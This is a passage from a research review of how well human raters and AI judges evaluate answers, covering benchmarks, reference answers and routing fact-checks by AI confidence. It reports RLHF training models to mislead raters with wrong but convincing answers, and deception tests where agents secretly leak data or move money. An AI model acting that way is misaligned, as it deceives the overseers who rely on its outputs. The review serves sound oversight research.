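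The replication covered only one of the three training runs and involved no human raters. The repaired model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and we do not know whether people would find those errors easier or harder to catch. On APPS, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they did not repeat the training. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there, and they accept the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

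Wen and colleagues responded that the flawed rewards were deliberate, because real raters also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but the QuALITY experiment only shows what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and its reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the 24-point rise should not be taken as typical. Still, very hard tasks may well put both the model and its overseers in that position, even when both have the full text.

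### Non-experts with a rubric

Wen and colleagues did not compare their human raters with an AI judge. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with non-expert human graders on two tasks. Three administrative assistants together graded 141 school essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology each graded 48 answers to technical biology questions. The human and AI graders used the same scoring guide, and their error was the average distance from experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale.

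After adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' 16% on the essays and 1.5 points lower than their 14% on biology. The biology gap was not statistically significant. Without the adjustment, it is 5.3 points and significant, because the non-experts' plain average error was 18.7%. The adjusted biology figure therefore seems to compare GPT-4.1 with one of the more accurate non-experts rather than the average one.

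Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak. They calculate that the study could reliably detect only differences larger than the adjusted ones it found. They also give conflicting accounts of whether they discouraged graders from using outside tools, and they do not break down the human results by difficulty. The difference in cost is much clearer. Grading 47 essays took a person about five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. Even at online crowdwork wages, people would cost about 400 times as much as GPT-4.1.

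The non-experts did surprisingly well in biology, considering how badly outsiders did on GPQA. The scoring guide probably explains this. Biologists with doctorates had listed the points each answer should contain, and graders only had to mark each point as present or absent. The list already contained much of the necessary knowledge, so graders could score answers to questions they could not have answered themselves.

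### Objective and subjective preferences

AI tools can also supply missing knowledge. To train the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people and AI models decide which of two responses was better. They then relabelled a human-verified set of pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels. They counted a preference as objective if its label was uncontroversial and as subjective if people might reasonably disagree.

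| Method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation, plus similar pairs that people had labelled | 93% | 84% |

People without tools beat the AI by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Combining AI with human curation beat people alone by 6 points on objective pairs but only 1 on subjective ones. That makes sense if the AI mostly supplies facts and checks maths and code, which doesn't help much with judgments of taste.

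The comparison favours methods that resemble the one used to produce the original labels. The annotators could use search engines and leading AI models, but made the final decision themselves. The most successful method also drew its examples from the same human-labelled set. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when annotators could not tell which response was better, so the figures leave out the pairs that people found hardest.

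A separate experiment measured the quality of the reward model trained on the labels, which avoids scoring labels against similar labels. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good response should contain, the gain was 1.1 points, and when search engines and AI models were added, it was 3.2. Differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the notes is uncertain, but the full set of tools clearly helped. In another comparison, filtering by AI alone added 0.1 points, while filtering by people added 2.3.

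### What more pay, time and raters can fix

Raters can fail because they lack the knowledge or the time to judge an answer, or because training has shaped the answer to win their approval. A developer with a larger budget can do something about each problem, but no single remedy works for all three.

| | Higher pay for the same raters | More time per item | More raters of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
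| Missing knowledge | No | Little | Only if some of them know the answer |
| Missing time | Little, if they already use all of it | Yes | Partly, if they can divide the work |
| Answers shaped to win approval | No | Partly, until training adapts | A majority vote can make it worse |

Extra money improves raters' verdicts mainly when it buys time or expertise. Wen and colleagues already paid double for correct verdicts on QuALITY, and raters used all the time they had, so a larger bonus would probably have changed little. Spending the same money on longer sessions would have helped more, because people working without a time limit had set the correct answers. For GPQA questions, the money would have to go to experts, and even they would reach only 65–74% accuracy.

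Extra raters can make up for missing knowledge only if they know different things. The GPQA outsiders' 34% accuracy fits two explanations equally well. If 12% of them know the answer to each question and the rest guess at random, the correct option gets 34% of the votes and each wrong one 22%, so a large enough panel would nearly always choose correctly. If they all know the answers to the same 12% of questions and guess on the rest, a panel of any size would stay at about 34%. On SHADE-Arena, where voting did not help lay raters, the raters seem more likely to have lacked the same knowledge.

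A scoring guide or an AI tool can give non-experts some of the knowledge they lack for much less than an expert would cost. But raters who rely on the same AI models may repeat those models' mistakes, which would make their verdicts less useful as an independent check.

More time also helps raters judge answers shaped to win approval, since a careful reading of the passage exposes an invented quotation. But if the model is then trained on these slower verdicts, it will learn to avoid the errors that careful readers catch, and its remaining errors will be ones that even they miss. A better reward addresses the problem during training, as the control with the true reward showed, but it requires a reliable way to tell which answers are correct, which may not exist for very hard tasks.

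Adding raters and taking a majority vote can increase the share of wrong answers accepted. Before RLHF with the task-specific reward, each QuALITY rater accepted 41% of wrong answers. If raters erred independently and all wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of three would have accepted 37%. After RLHF, the individual rate was 65%, and under the same assumptions the majority would have accepted 72%. Requiring all three to approve would lower that to 28%, but if each rater accepts 80% of correct answers, this rule would also reject almost half of the correct ones.

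## AI judges on problems they cannot solve

Like people, AI judges are much less accurate on questions they cannot answer themselves, but giving them a correct answer from someone else restores most of the lost accuracy.

### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test for AI judges, from exam, puzzle and contest questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and graded the answers automatically. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. A second model rechecked the grades so that no answer counted as wrong just because of its formatting.

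Both answers in a pair come from the same model and are written in much the same style, so a judge gains nothing by preferring one model's writing. Tan and colleagues also reasoned that if a model cannot answer a question consistently, it will struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

AI judges often favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. To control for this, Tan and colleagues showed each pair twice, once in each order. A judge scored a point for choosing the correct answer both times, or for choosing it once and declaring a tie the other time. The table gives the results in percent.

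| Field | Pairs | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4o, told to solve first | o3-mini (high effort), told to solve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 48.0 | 54.1 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 66.1 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Coding | 42 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 100.0 |
| All | 350 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 80.9 |

Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing. A judge that guesses afresh for each order of the two answers scores only 25%, because it must be right both times, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. If GPT-4o guessed this way on the pairs where it didn't recognise the correct answer, it recognised the correct answer on about 35% of pairs. The 50% baseline applies only if it guessed the same answer in both orders, in which case it recognised about 2%.

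A later result supports the higher figure. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), GPT-4o judged each pair once and was right on 66.7%, about what a judge would score by recognising the correct answer in a third of the pairs and guessing on the rest. The prompts differed, so this is only a rough check, but GPT-4o was still guessing on most of the pairs.

### Scores since 2024

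Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning effort and 70.6% at its lowest. The extra effort raised its score from 69% to 90% on reasoning and from 83% to 100% on coding, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge. We would expect this if longer reasoning helps a judge work out an answer but can't supply a fact it never learned.

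By spring 2026, the best judges scored close to 100% on the benchmark. Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4. They had switched off the separate reasoning stage in several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In November, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reported 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 84.4% without. Both studies scored more leniently than Tan and colleagues, but the improvement is real, since GPT-4o scored 66.7% on the same test where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%.

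However, these judges were tested on mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, that model scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and only 44.8% on its own. A high score on JudgeBench therefore doesn't show how well a 2026 judge would catch the mistakes of a 2026 model.

A useful warning sign is how often a judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places, which can be measured without an answer key. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that judges changed their verdicts more often on harder tasks, and took this as a sign of guessing. They also built a larger successor to JudgeBench, with 1,483 pairs covering more kinds of reasoning. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs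 less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so the JudgeBench pairs were probably no longer hard for them.

### When checking is easier than solving

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying, so a judge can be reliable without being able to solve the problem. It is harder to check a claim that a certain route is the shortest one through 30 cities. A judge can measure the route but must also rule out a shorter one, which is most of the original problem. For a question of fact, a judge may have nothing to check except whether the fact is true.

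Most JudgeBench questions seem to be the harder-to-check kind. Tan and colleagues had four models both answer the questions and judge pairs of answers, and three of the models had scores within about two points on the two tasks. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The match is partly a coincidence, because a judge can guess between two answers while a solver usually has more possibilities. The differences between fields are more informative. All four models judged maths better than they solved it, by 5 to 27 points, and judged code worse than they wrote it, by 14 to 38 points. A judge can see a slip in a calculation on the page, but a program can look correct and still fail on an input the judge never considers.

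Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this link across levels of difficulty. They had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions one at a time. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. They defined a judge's accuracy as the average of how often it accepted correct solutions and how often it rejected wrong ones, so guessing gives 50%.

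On problems that the models solved in 40–50% of attempts, a judge's accuracy rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them. On problems they solved in only 10–30% of attempts, better solvers were hardly better judges. Accuracy levelled off at about 65% in maths and stayed flat in the other fields. None of these models is close to today's best, so the level at which judging stops improving has surely moved. But a stronger judge may still add little on problems far beyond its ability.

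The main effect of harder problems was that the judges rejected more correct solutions. The judges tended to work out their own answer and compare the given solution with it, so when their answer was wrong, a correct solution looked wrong to them. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found this kind of error in 39% of the wrongful rejections.

Whether judges caught wrong solutions depended more on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves and make obvious slips, while stronger models more often make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. That kind of mistake is hard for a judge to notice unless it can solve the problem.

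### Judging code without running it

Running a program is often the easiest way to check it, but judges in *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had to decide by reading alone. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs based on programming-contest problems. Each pair contains two programs, two repairs of a faulty program or two proposed test cases, and the judge must pick the only correct one. Models stronger than GPT-4o, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, wrote the answers.

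Of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 82.1%. Models without extended reasoning scored below 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 65.6% and beat models almost nine times its size that were trained specifically to judge. Some judges' accuracy changed by as much as 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second.

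Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at choosing between programs fell from 98.9% on easy pairs to 62.2% on hard ones. Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the top judges got a pair right, so some of this fall is inevitable.

Another of their tests gives better evidence that a strong model's mistakes are hard to judge. Each coding model wrote five programs per problem, and a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42.5% when it had written them itself. Part of the gap may come from differences in the problems, because each coding model's set included only problems that it sometimes failed.

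### What a reference answer changes

A judge with a correct reference answer only has to decide whether two answers agree, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit with 200 questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance. Six models answered them, and three analysts with degrees in finance labelled each response correct or incorrect.

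On questions that GPT-4o had itself answered wrongly, its agreement score with the analysts was only 0.21. Giving it its own answer as a reference raised the score only to 0.24, but giving it an answer written by a person raised it to 0.67. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the human reference raised the score less, from 0.46 to 0.59. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts better with human references than GPT-4o did with AI-written ones. The analysts had also seen the human references, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

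A wrong reference answer can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, when it is 3. A judge that relies on this reference will reject every correct answer to the question.

AI-written references work well when the model that writes them can answer the questions. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a verdict without writing out their reasoning. Without references, they scored 67–85% on JudgeBench. When GPT-5.6 wrote one reference per question, 11 of them scored 90–93%, about as well as the best reasoning judges, and the weakest model rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. The references in effect passed GPT-5.6's problem-solving ability on to cheaper judges, and would also have passed on its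 mistakes.

References did not always help. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four responses, the two strongest decision models scored 5 and 8 points lower with references. Subramanian had asked only whether a response's final answer agreed with the reference, which is a poor test if responses can be good or bad in other ways.

### Judges that ignore the reference

A judge can also fail by ignoring the reference it has. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Some replacements were random names or terms of the same type, and others were plausible wrong answers. In one random replacement, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judge had to decide whether an answer matched the given reference, so it should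 have accepted "Joyce John II" and rejected "Buffon".

Lee and colleagues ran 13 judges on four sets of questions. The table shows the judges' accuracy on one set, made up of science questions, before and after the swap.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
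| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges' most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. They followed a changed reference almost perfectly when it agreed with what they already believed, which shows that they understood the task. They made more mistakes when the replacement was a famous person, and fewer on questions whose answers change quickly, where they presumably had weaker beliefs.

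Firmer instructions only partly solved the problem. On the science questions with random replacements, they cut GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, so the problem is much smaller in at least one newer model.

This experiment measures whether a judge follows its reference, which is not always desirable. The swapped references were false, so rejecting one, such as the triangle reference, would help the user. The worrying case is when the reference is right and the judge is confidently wrong. Krumdick and colleagues' results are more reassuring about that case, because GPT-4o agreed with people far more often once it had a human reference, even on questions it had answered wrongly. Those references included the full working, which may be more persuasive than a name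 alone. A developer can check a particular judge by collecting questions it gets wrong, supplying the correct answers and seeing whether its verdicts change.

### One correct answer or many verdicts

On a hard question with a definite answer, an expert's time is often better spent writing the answer than judging responses. Krumdick and colleagues report that each business and finance question took about an hour to create. Suppose an expert needs an hour to write and check a reference answer, and ten minutes to judge one response without it. Writing the reference takes less time than judging more than six responses. Judging 16 responses would take one expert 2 hours and 40 minutes, or 8 hours in total if three experts judged each one. The same reference also works for every later model that answers the question.

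The gain in accuracy can matter more than the time. One person who can solve the problem can supply the knowledge the AI judge lacks, which extra raters with the same gap cannot do. But a single mistake in the reference answer affects every verdict on that question, so the answer is worth checking a second time. Krumdick and colleagues had each of their reference answers verified at least twice.

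Reference answers work best for questions that have one stable answer and will be answered many times, such as calculations, exam questions and settled facts. They work less well for essays, advice or designs, because a good response may look nothing like the reference. Programs also vary, but a developer can write tests instead of a model answer. Mathematical proofs can take different routes to the same result, so a single reference proof is an incomplete guide for an AI grader.

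On the hardest questions, nobody may be able to write a correct reference answer. For example, references written by one GPQA expert would mislead the judge on at least a quarter of the questions. For an unsolved research problem or a forecast, no answer exists yet. A judge can still be reliable if a proposed solution is easy to check, as a factorisation is. Otherwise its verdict depends on its own ability to solve the problem, and neither more human votes nor an AI-written reference can replace the missing answer.

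## Fact-checking: people ahead where the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI model check the same sentences, and both could look up facts with web search. The AI was more accurate overall, but people were more accurate on the sentences where the AI was least confident, which is why dividing the work by AI confidence helped.

### The sentences and the judges

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be that certain nutrients fertilise algae. A judge had to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and a sentence with several claims counted as accurate only if all of them were. The reference label was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking.

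The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence on each claim, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer, and the share of remaining runs that gave it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs gave that verdict, for example, confidence was 0.61. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because there are only two possible verdicts.

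The human judges were 475 lay raters, recruited online for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. They gave each sentence an average of 5.5 verdicts. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which slightly lowered people's scores relative to the AI's, since the AI always gave a verdict.

### Accuracy on either side of the threshold

The AI's verdict matched the reference label on 87.7% of sentences. Single raters averaged 75.1%, and the majority of raters reached 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority's otherwise. This rule sent 280 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

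The AI was right on about 1,682 of all 1,918 sentences and on 169 of the 280, so it was right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638, or 92%. The same subtraction gives 1,346, or 82%, for the human majority.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI | Human majority | Human lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% | −10 |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | +11 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | −7 |

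The AI's accuracy fell by 32 points between the two groups, and people's by 11. The AI also fell further in log-odds, by 2.1 compared with 0.6 for people. The paper's appendix gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. If that figure is right, people would have scored 87% on the confident group and fallen by 16 points, half as far as the AI.

Routing improved accuracy slightly. People's 11-point lead on 280 sentences amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts, or 1.6% of the whole set. At the raters' average speed of 25 verdicts an hour, judging those 280 sentences took about 61 hours, or two hours of paid work for each net correction. Having people judge everything would have taken nearly seven times as long and reduced accuracy.

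Routing also left about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors uncorrected, because they were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Raising the threshold would have sent more of these errors to people, but also many sentences that the AI judged better than people did. Routing beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74. At that point, the correct verdicts lost by giving people the additional sentences roughly cancelled out those gained on the original 280.

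### What help to give the raters

Jain and colleagues next tried to make people more accurate on the sentences that the router sent them. They tested whether the AI's fact-checks would help, even though the AI was right less often than people on these sentences. They divided a new round of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations ("evidence"), reasoning, verdict or confidence. One of the nine saw a debate, made up of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

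The table shows single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups, and the correction opportunity and risk that their accuracy implies. The 45% figure is also calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Correction opportunity | Correction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 24% | 17% |
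| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 25% | 13% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 18% | 8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed the AI too often. When the AI was right, they avoided about half of the mistakes that unassisted raters made, but they also missed many of the AI's mistakes that people could otherwise have corrected. This over-reliance was statistically significant in the groups that saw the verdict with either the AI's confidence or its evidence and reasoning, but not in the group that saw the verdict alone.

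Showing raters evidence without the AI's conclusions helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI can reach a wrong verdict from sound search results, so a rater who reads the same quotation may still reach the right answer. Search results alone made almost no difference, possibly because raters had to pick out the relevant passages themselves. The debate group scored lowest, at 64.9%. Its raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

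Evidence alone was the only one of the nine forms of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But with nine comparisons, a result that strong would appear by chance nearly a fifth of the time even if none of the nine had any effect, so the case for evidence alone is weaker than it looks. The larger benefit on sentences that the AI judged correctly (p = 0.009) is stronger support for it.

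In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Explanations did not make people significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict (39% with an explanation of the verdict, 36% without one). Every group saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, so the study could test what an explanation adds to a verdict, but not how the verdict itself affects people's judgment. For that reason, and because it used only eight claims, the study is weak evidence against the finding on over-reliance. It does support giving raters evidence they can read on the same screen. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas few people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources.

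Offering a bonus for accuracy did little to reduce over-reliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Unassisted raters then did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, rising from 61% to 67%, but their overall accuracy barely changed. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on the AI's errors than those who worked unassisted.

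### Practice and the 91.3% result

Accuracy in the study was highest when the AI's low-confidence sentences went to people who were given evidence. Jain and colleagues had 264 raters judge these 280 sentences with search results and evidence, and took the majority verdict. The raters were right on 84.5% of the sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the sentences went to unassisted people.

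However, the unassisted verdicts in this comparison came from the first round, and many of the raters who saw evidence had practised since. In a third round, with raters from the same pool, single unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing to these more experienced raters gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance, so practice could account for about half of the apparent two-point gain. Jain and colleagues also suggest that practice contributed to the 91.3% result.

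The third-round raters did not measurably benefit from evidence, and routing with it reached 90.5%. The AI's full output, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The researchers conclude that assistance has to change as raters improve. That is plausible, since a rater who has learned to find good sources gains less from someone else's search. But the earlier benefit of evidence may also have been partly luck, and the study's data can't show which explanation is right.

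Practice may not explain why the raters improved. Those who came back may have been more able or more careful than those who left. Raters in the third round also worked more slowly, completing 13 sentences an hour compared with 25 in the first round, though three of the four groups also had AI output to read.

Routing worked more consistently than assistance did. In every round, people were more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences, with or without help.

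### Low confidence and difficulty

The researchers sorted the sentences by the AI's confidence, which alone would make the AI's accuracy fall faster than people's. The study therefore doesn't show that people's accuracy falls more slowly than an AI's as facts get harder to check. Suppose people were right on 80% of the sentences whether or not the AI was sure, while the AI was right on 92% of the sentences it was sure of and 60% of the others. People would trail by 12 points in the first group and lead by 20 in the second, even though the second group was no harder for them.

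The sentences the AI was unsure about seem to have been somewhat harder for people too, whose accuracy fell by 11 points. Within that group, single raters also did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. But what is hard for AI may well be only loosely related to what is hard for people. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared difficulty labels based on people with how often eight language models failed the same maths contest problems. The correlation was 0.35 on one set of problems and 0.54 on another. They also measured how much a single model's answers varied over repeated attempts, which is close to the confidence measure in the fact-checking study. The correlation between this variation and the other models' failure rate was about 0.51. Confidence of this kind is therefore a moderate guide to what is hard for AI models, and probably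 a weaker guide to what is hard for people.

An AI judge can also be unsure because the question is open to dispute. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates this kind of uncertainty from the judge's ignorance. More human verdicts can correct ignorance, but they can't settle a question on which informed people disagree. Lail tested the distinction on 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Asking for extra labels where the judge seemed ignorant removed 83% more error than asking for them where its total uncertainty was highest. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked nearly as well, so the distinction's practical value is still unproven.

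Lail's results also suggest that developers should not ask the model how sure it is as a substitute for running it repeatedly. On the same sentence pairs, the judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, but its predictions of how people would answer were often far off.

### A threshold chosen on the test data

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among those that gave the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Picking the best of several thresholds favours one that did well partly by chance, and the reported p-value for the gain over the AI alone (p = 0.012) is not adjusted for this.

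The exact threshold probably mattered little. Routing beat the AI at a range of thresholds, and with the third round's unassisted verdicts, a threshold of 0.62 gave 90.3% and the best alternative, 0.70, gave 90.4%. But only the human verdicts were new in that round, so we still don't know how well the rule would work on new sentences or with a different AI. Xu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that routing gained only 0.4 points over AI alone on a wider range of tasks.

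A developer can set the threshold on one sample and test it on another. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) goes further and presents a method for deciding when to rely on an AI judge's verdict while guaranteeing a level of agreement with people. Because the guarantee is of agreement rather than accuracy, it is less useful in fact-checking than in tasks where human verdicts are the standard.

### Reference labels made by people

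The reference labels also came from human raters, which could favour the human judges. If trained raters and lay raters misread the same sources in the same way, their shared mistake would count as a correct human verdict and an AI error. Jain and colleagues themselves checked some of the labels and found them very accurate.

Other fact-checking datasets have contained many bad labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement. They found 6.7% of the labels were wrong and another 9.1% of the items were ambiguous. They used AI models to flag suspicious labels, then inspected 344 items by hand. The AI verdict was clearly mistaken in only 68 of these. But other AI judges had already approved the AI's reasoning on these items, and the inspectors saw that reasoning, which may have swayed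 them. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the AI fact-checkers, and one model dropped from second place to fifth.

A similar rate of label errors could greatly affect the result on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where people led by about 30 verdicts. If a label is wrong and the human majority agrees with it while the AI does not, correcting it lowers the human score by one and raises the AI's by one. Fifteen such labels, or about 5% of the 280, would erase the lead. Errors in the other direction would increase it, so the lead is at risk only if the trained raters tended to make the same mistakes as the lay raters. A second panel could test for this in a few days by reviewing the 280 sentences with both the AI's evidence and the original labels.

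### The rising side of the curve

People trailed the AI by 10 points on sentences where it was confident and led by 11 where it was not. This is at most the rising side of an inverted U, because the results don't show people's lead shrinking again on still harder sentences.

The sentences were probably too easy to show people's lead disappearing, which would require their accuracy to fall close to the AI's. The sentences came from ordinary chatbot answers, and even in the low-confidence group the human majority was right 71% of the time, or 84.5% with evidence and more practice. Sentences hard enough are difficult to find with the confidence scale because it stops at 0.5, so a sentence that the AI could nearly work out can get the same score as one that nobody could verify.

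Human fact-checkers, including experts, can fail on harder claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers included some hidden test claims with known answers, most of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and supporting evidence from increasingly capable AI systems. Some of that rise must come from the better AI systems, so it doesn't measure what the specialists added. The study shows that people's unaided accuracy falls on harder material, but not whether their lead over AI also falls.

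Bao and colleagues found that a strong AI model's advantage over weaker ones grew with difficulty, then shrank on the hardest questions. On 200 maths and general-knowledge questions, replacing the weaker models' answers with GPT-5.4's lowered accuracy by 6 points on the easiest questions but raised it by 31 points on easy ones, 46 on hard ones and 33 on the hardest. The weaker models scored exactly 100% on the easiest questions and 0% on the hardest, so the difficulty groups may have been based partly on their results, which would produce some of this pattern. Still, GPT-5.4 answered only a third of the hardest questions correctly, which limited the improvement there.

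This led Bao and colleagues to try a router with two thresholds, which hands off questions of middling confidence and keeps those with the highest and lowest confidence. It beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 points, mostly by less than one. A router that sends work to people would need the lower threshold only if people's lead over the AI disappears on the hardest items. Testing that in fact-checking would require claims on which even people with good evidence do little better than chance, and reference labels more reliable than either the people or the AI.

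## Knowledge, reasoning and safety tasks: a small and hard-to-find human advantage

Fact-checking suits lay raters because anyone who finds a good source can check a sentence against it. Rishub Jain, who co-led the fact-checking study, later directed two studies that covered more kinds of task, many of them harder for people. In both, people were right on some items that the AI got wrong, but the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

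### Accuracy on nine sets of questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared lay raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions from nine sources. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Search contain factual questions, and some FACTS questions need several look-ups in a row. BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions written by experts. The sources also include GPQA Diamond and the harder QuALITY questions about long texts.

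The other three sources test whether a judge can spot deception. The judge reads a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and says whether the assistant's behaviour is suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor that seems helpful may be trying to get the user to click a suspicious link, run disguised code or find a researcher's email address. In Web of Lies, the assistant may be defending a false answer. In SHADE-Arena, an agent doing routine office work may also be leaking data or moving money.

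The 420 raters came from an online pool of people experienced in evaluating AI, and spent about three minutes on each question. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The table compares the majority verdict of three raters with GPT-5-mini's answer on the held-out test data. The last column shows the correction opportunity.

| Source | People | AI | Human lead (points) | People right, AI wrong |
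|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 81.7% | 98.3% | −17 | under 2% |
| FACTS Search | 69.4% | 86.7% | −17 | 6.1% |
| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | +2 | 11.7% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% | −8 | 11.7% |
| QuALITY | 61.1% | 80.6% | −19 | 8.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.3% | 68.2% | −24 | 10.2% |
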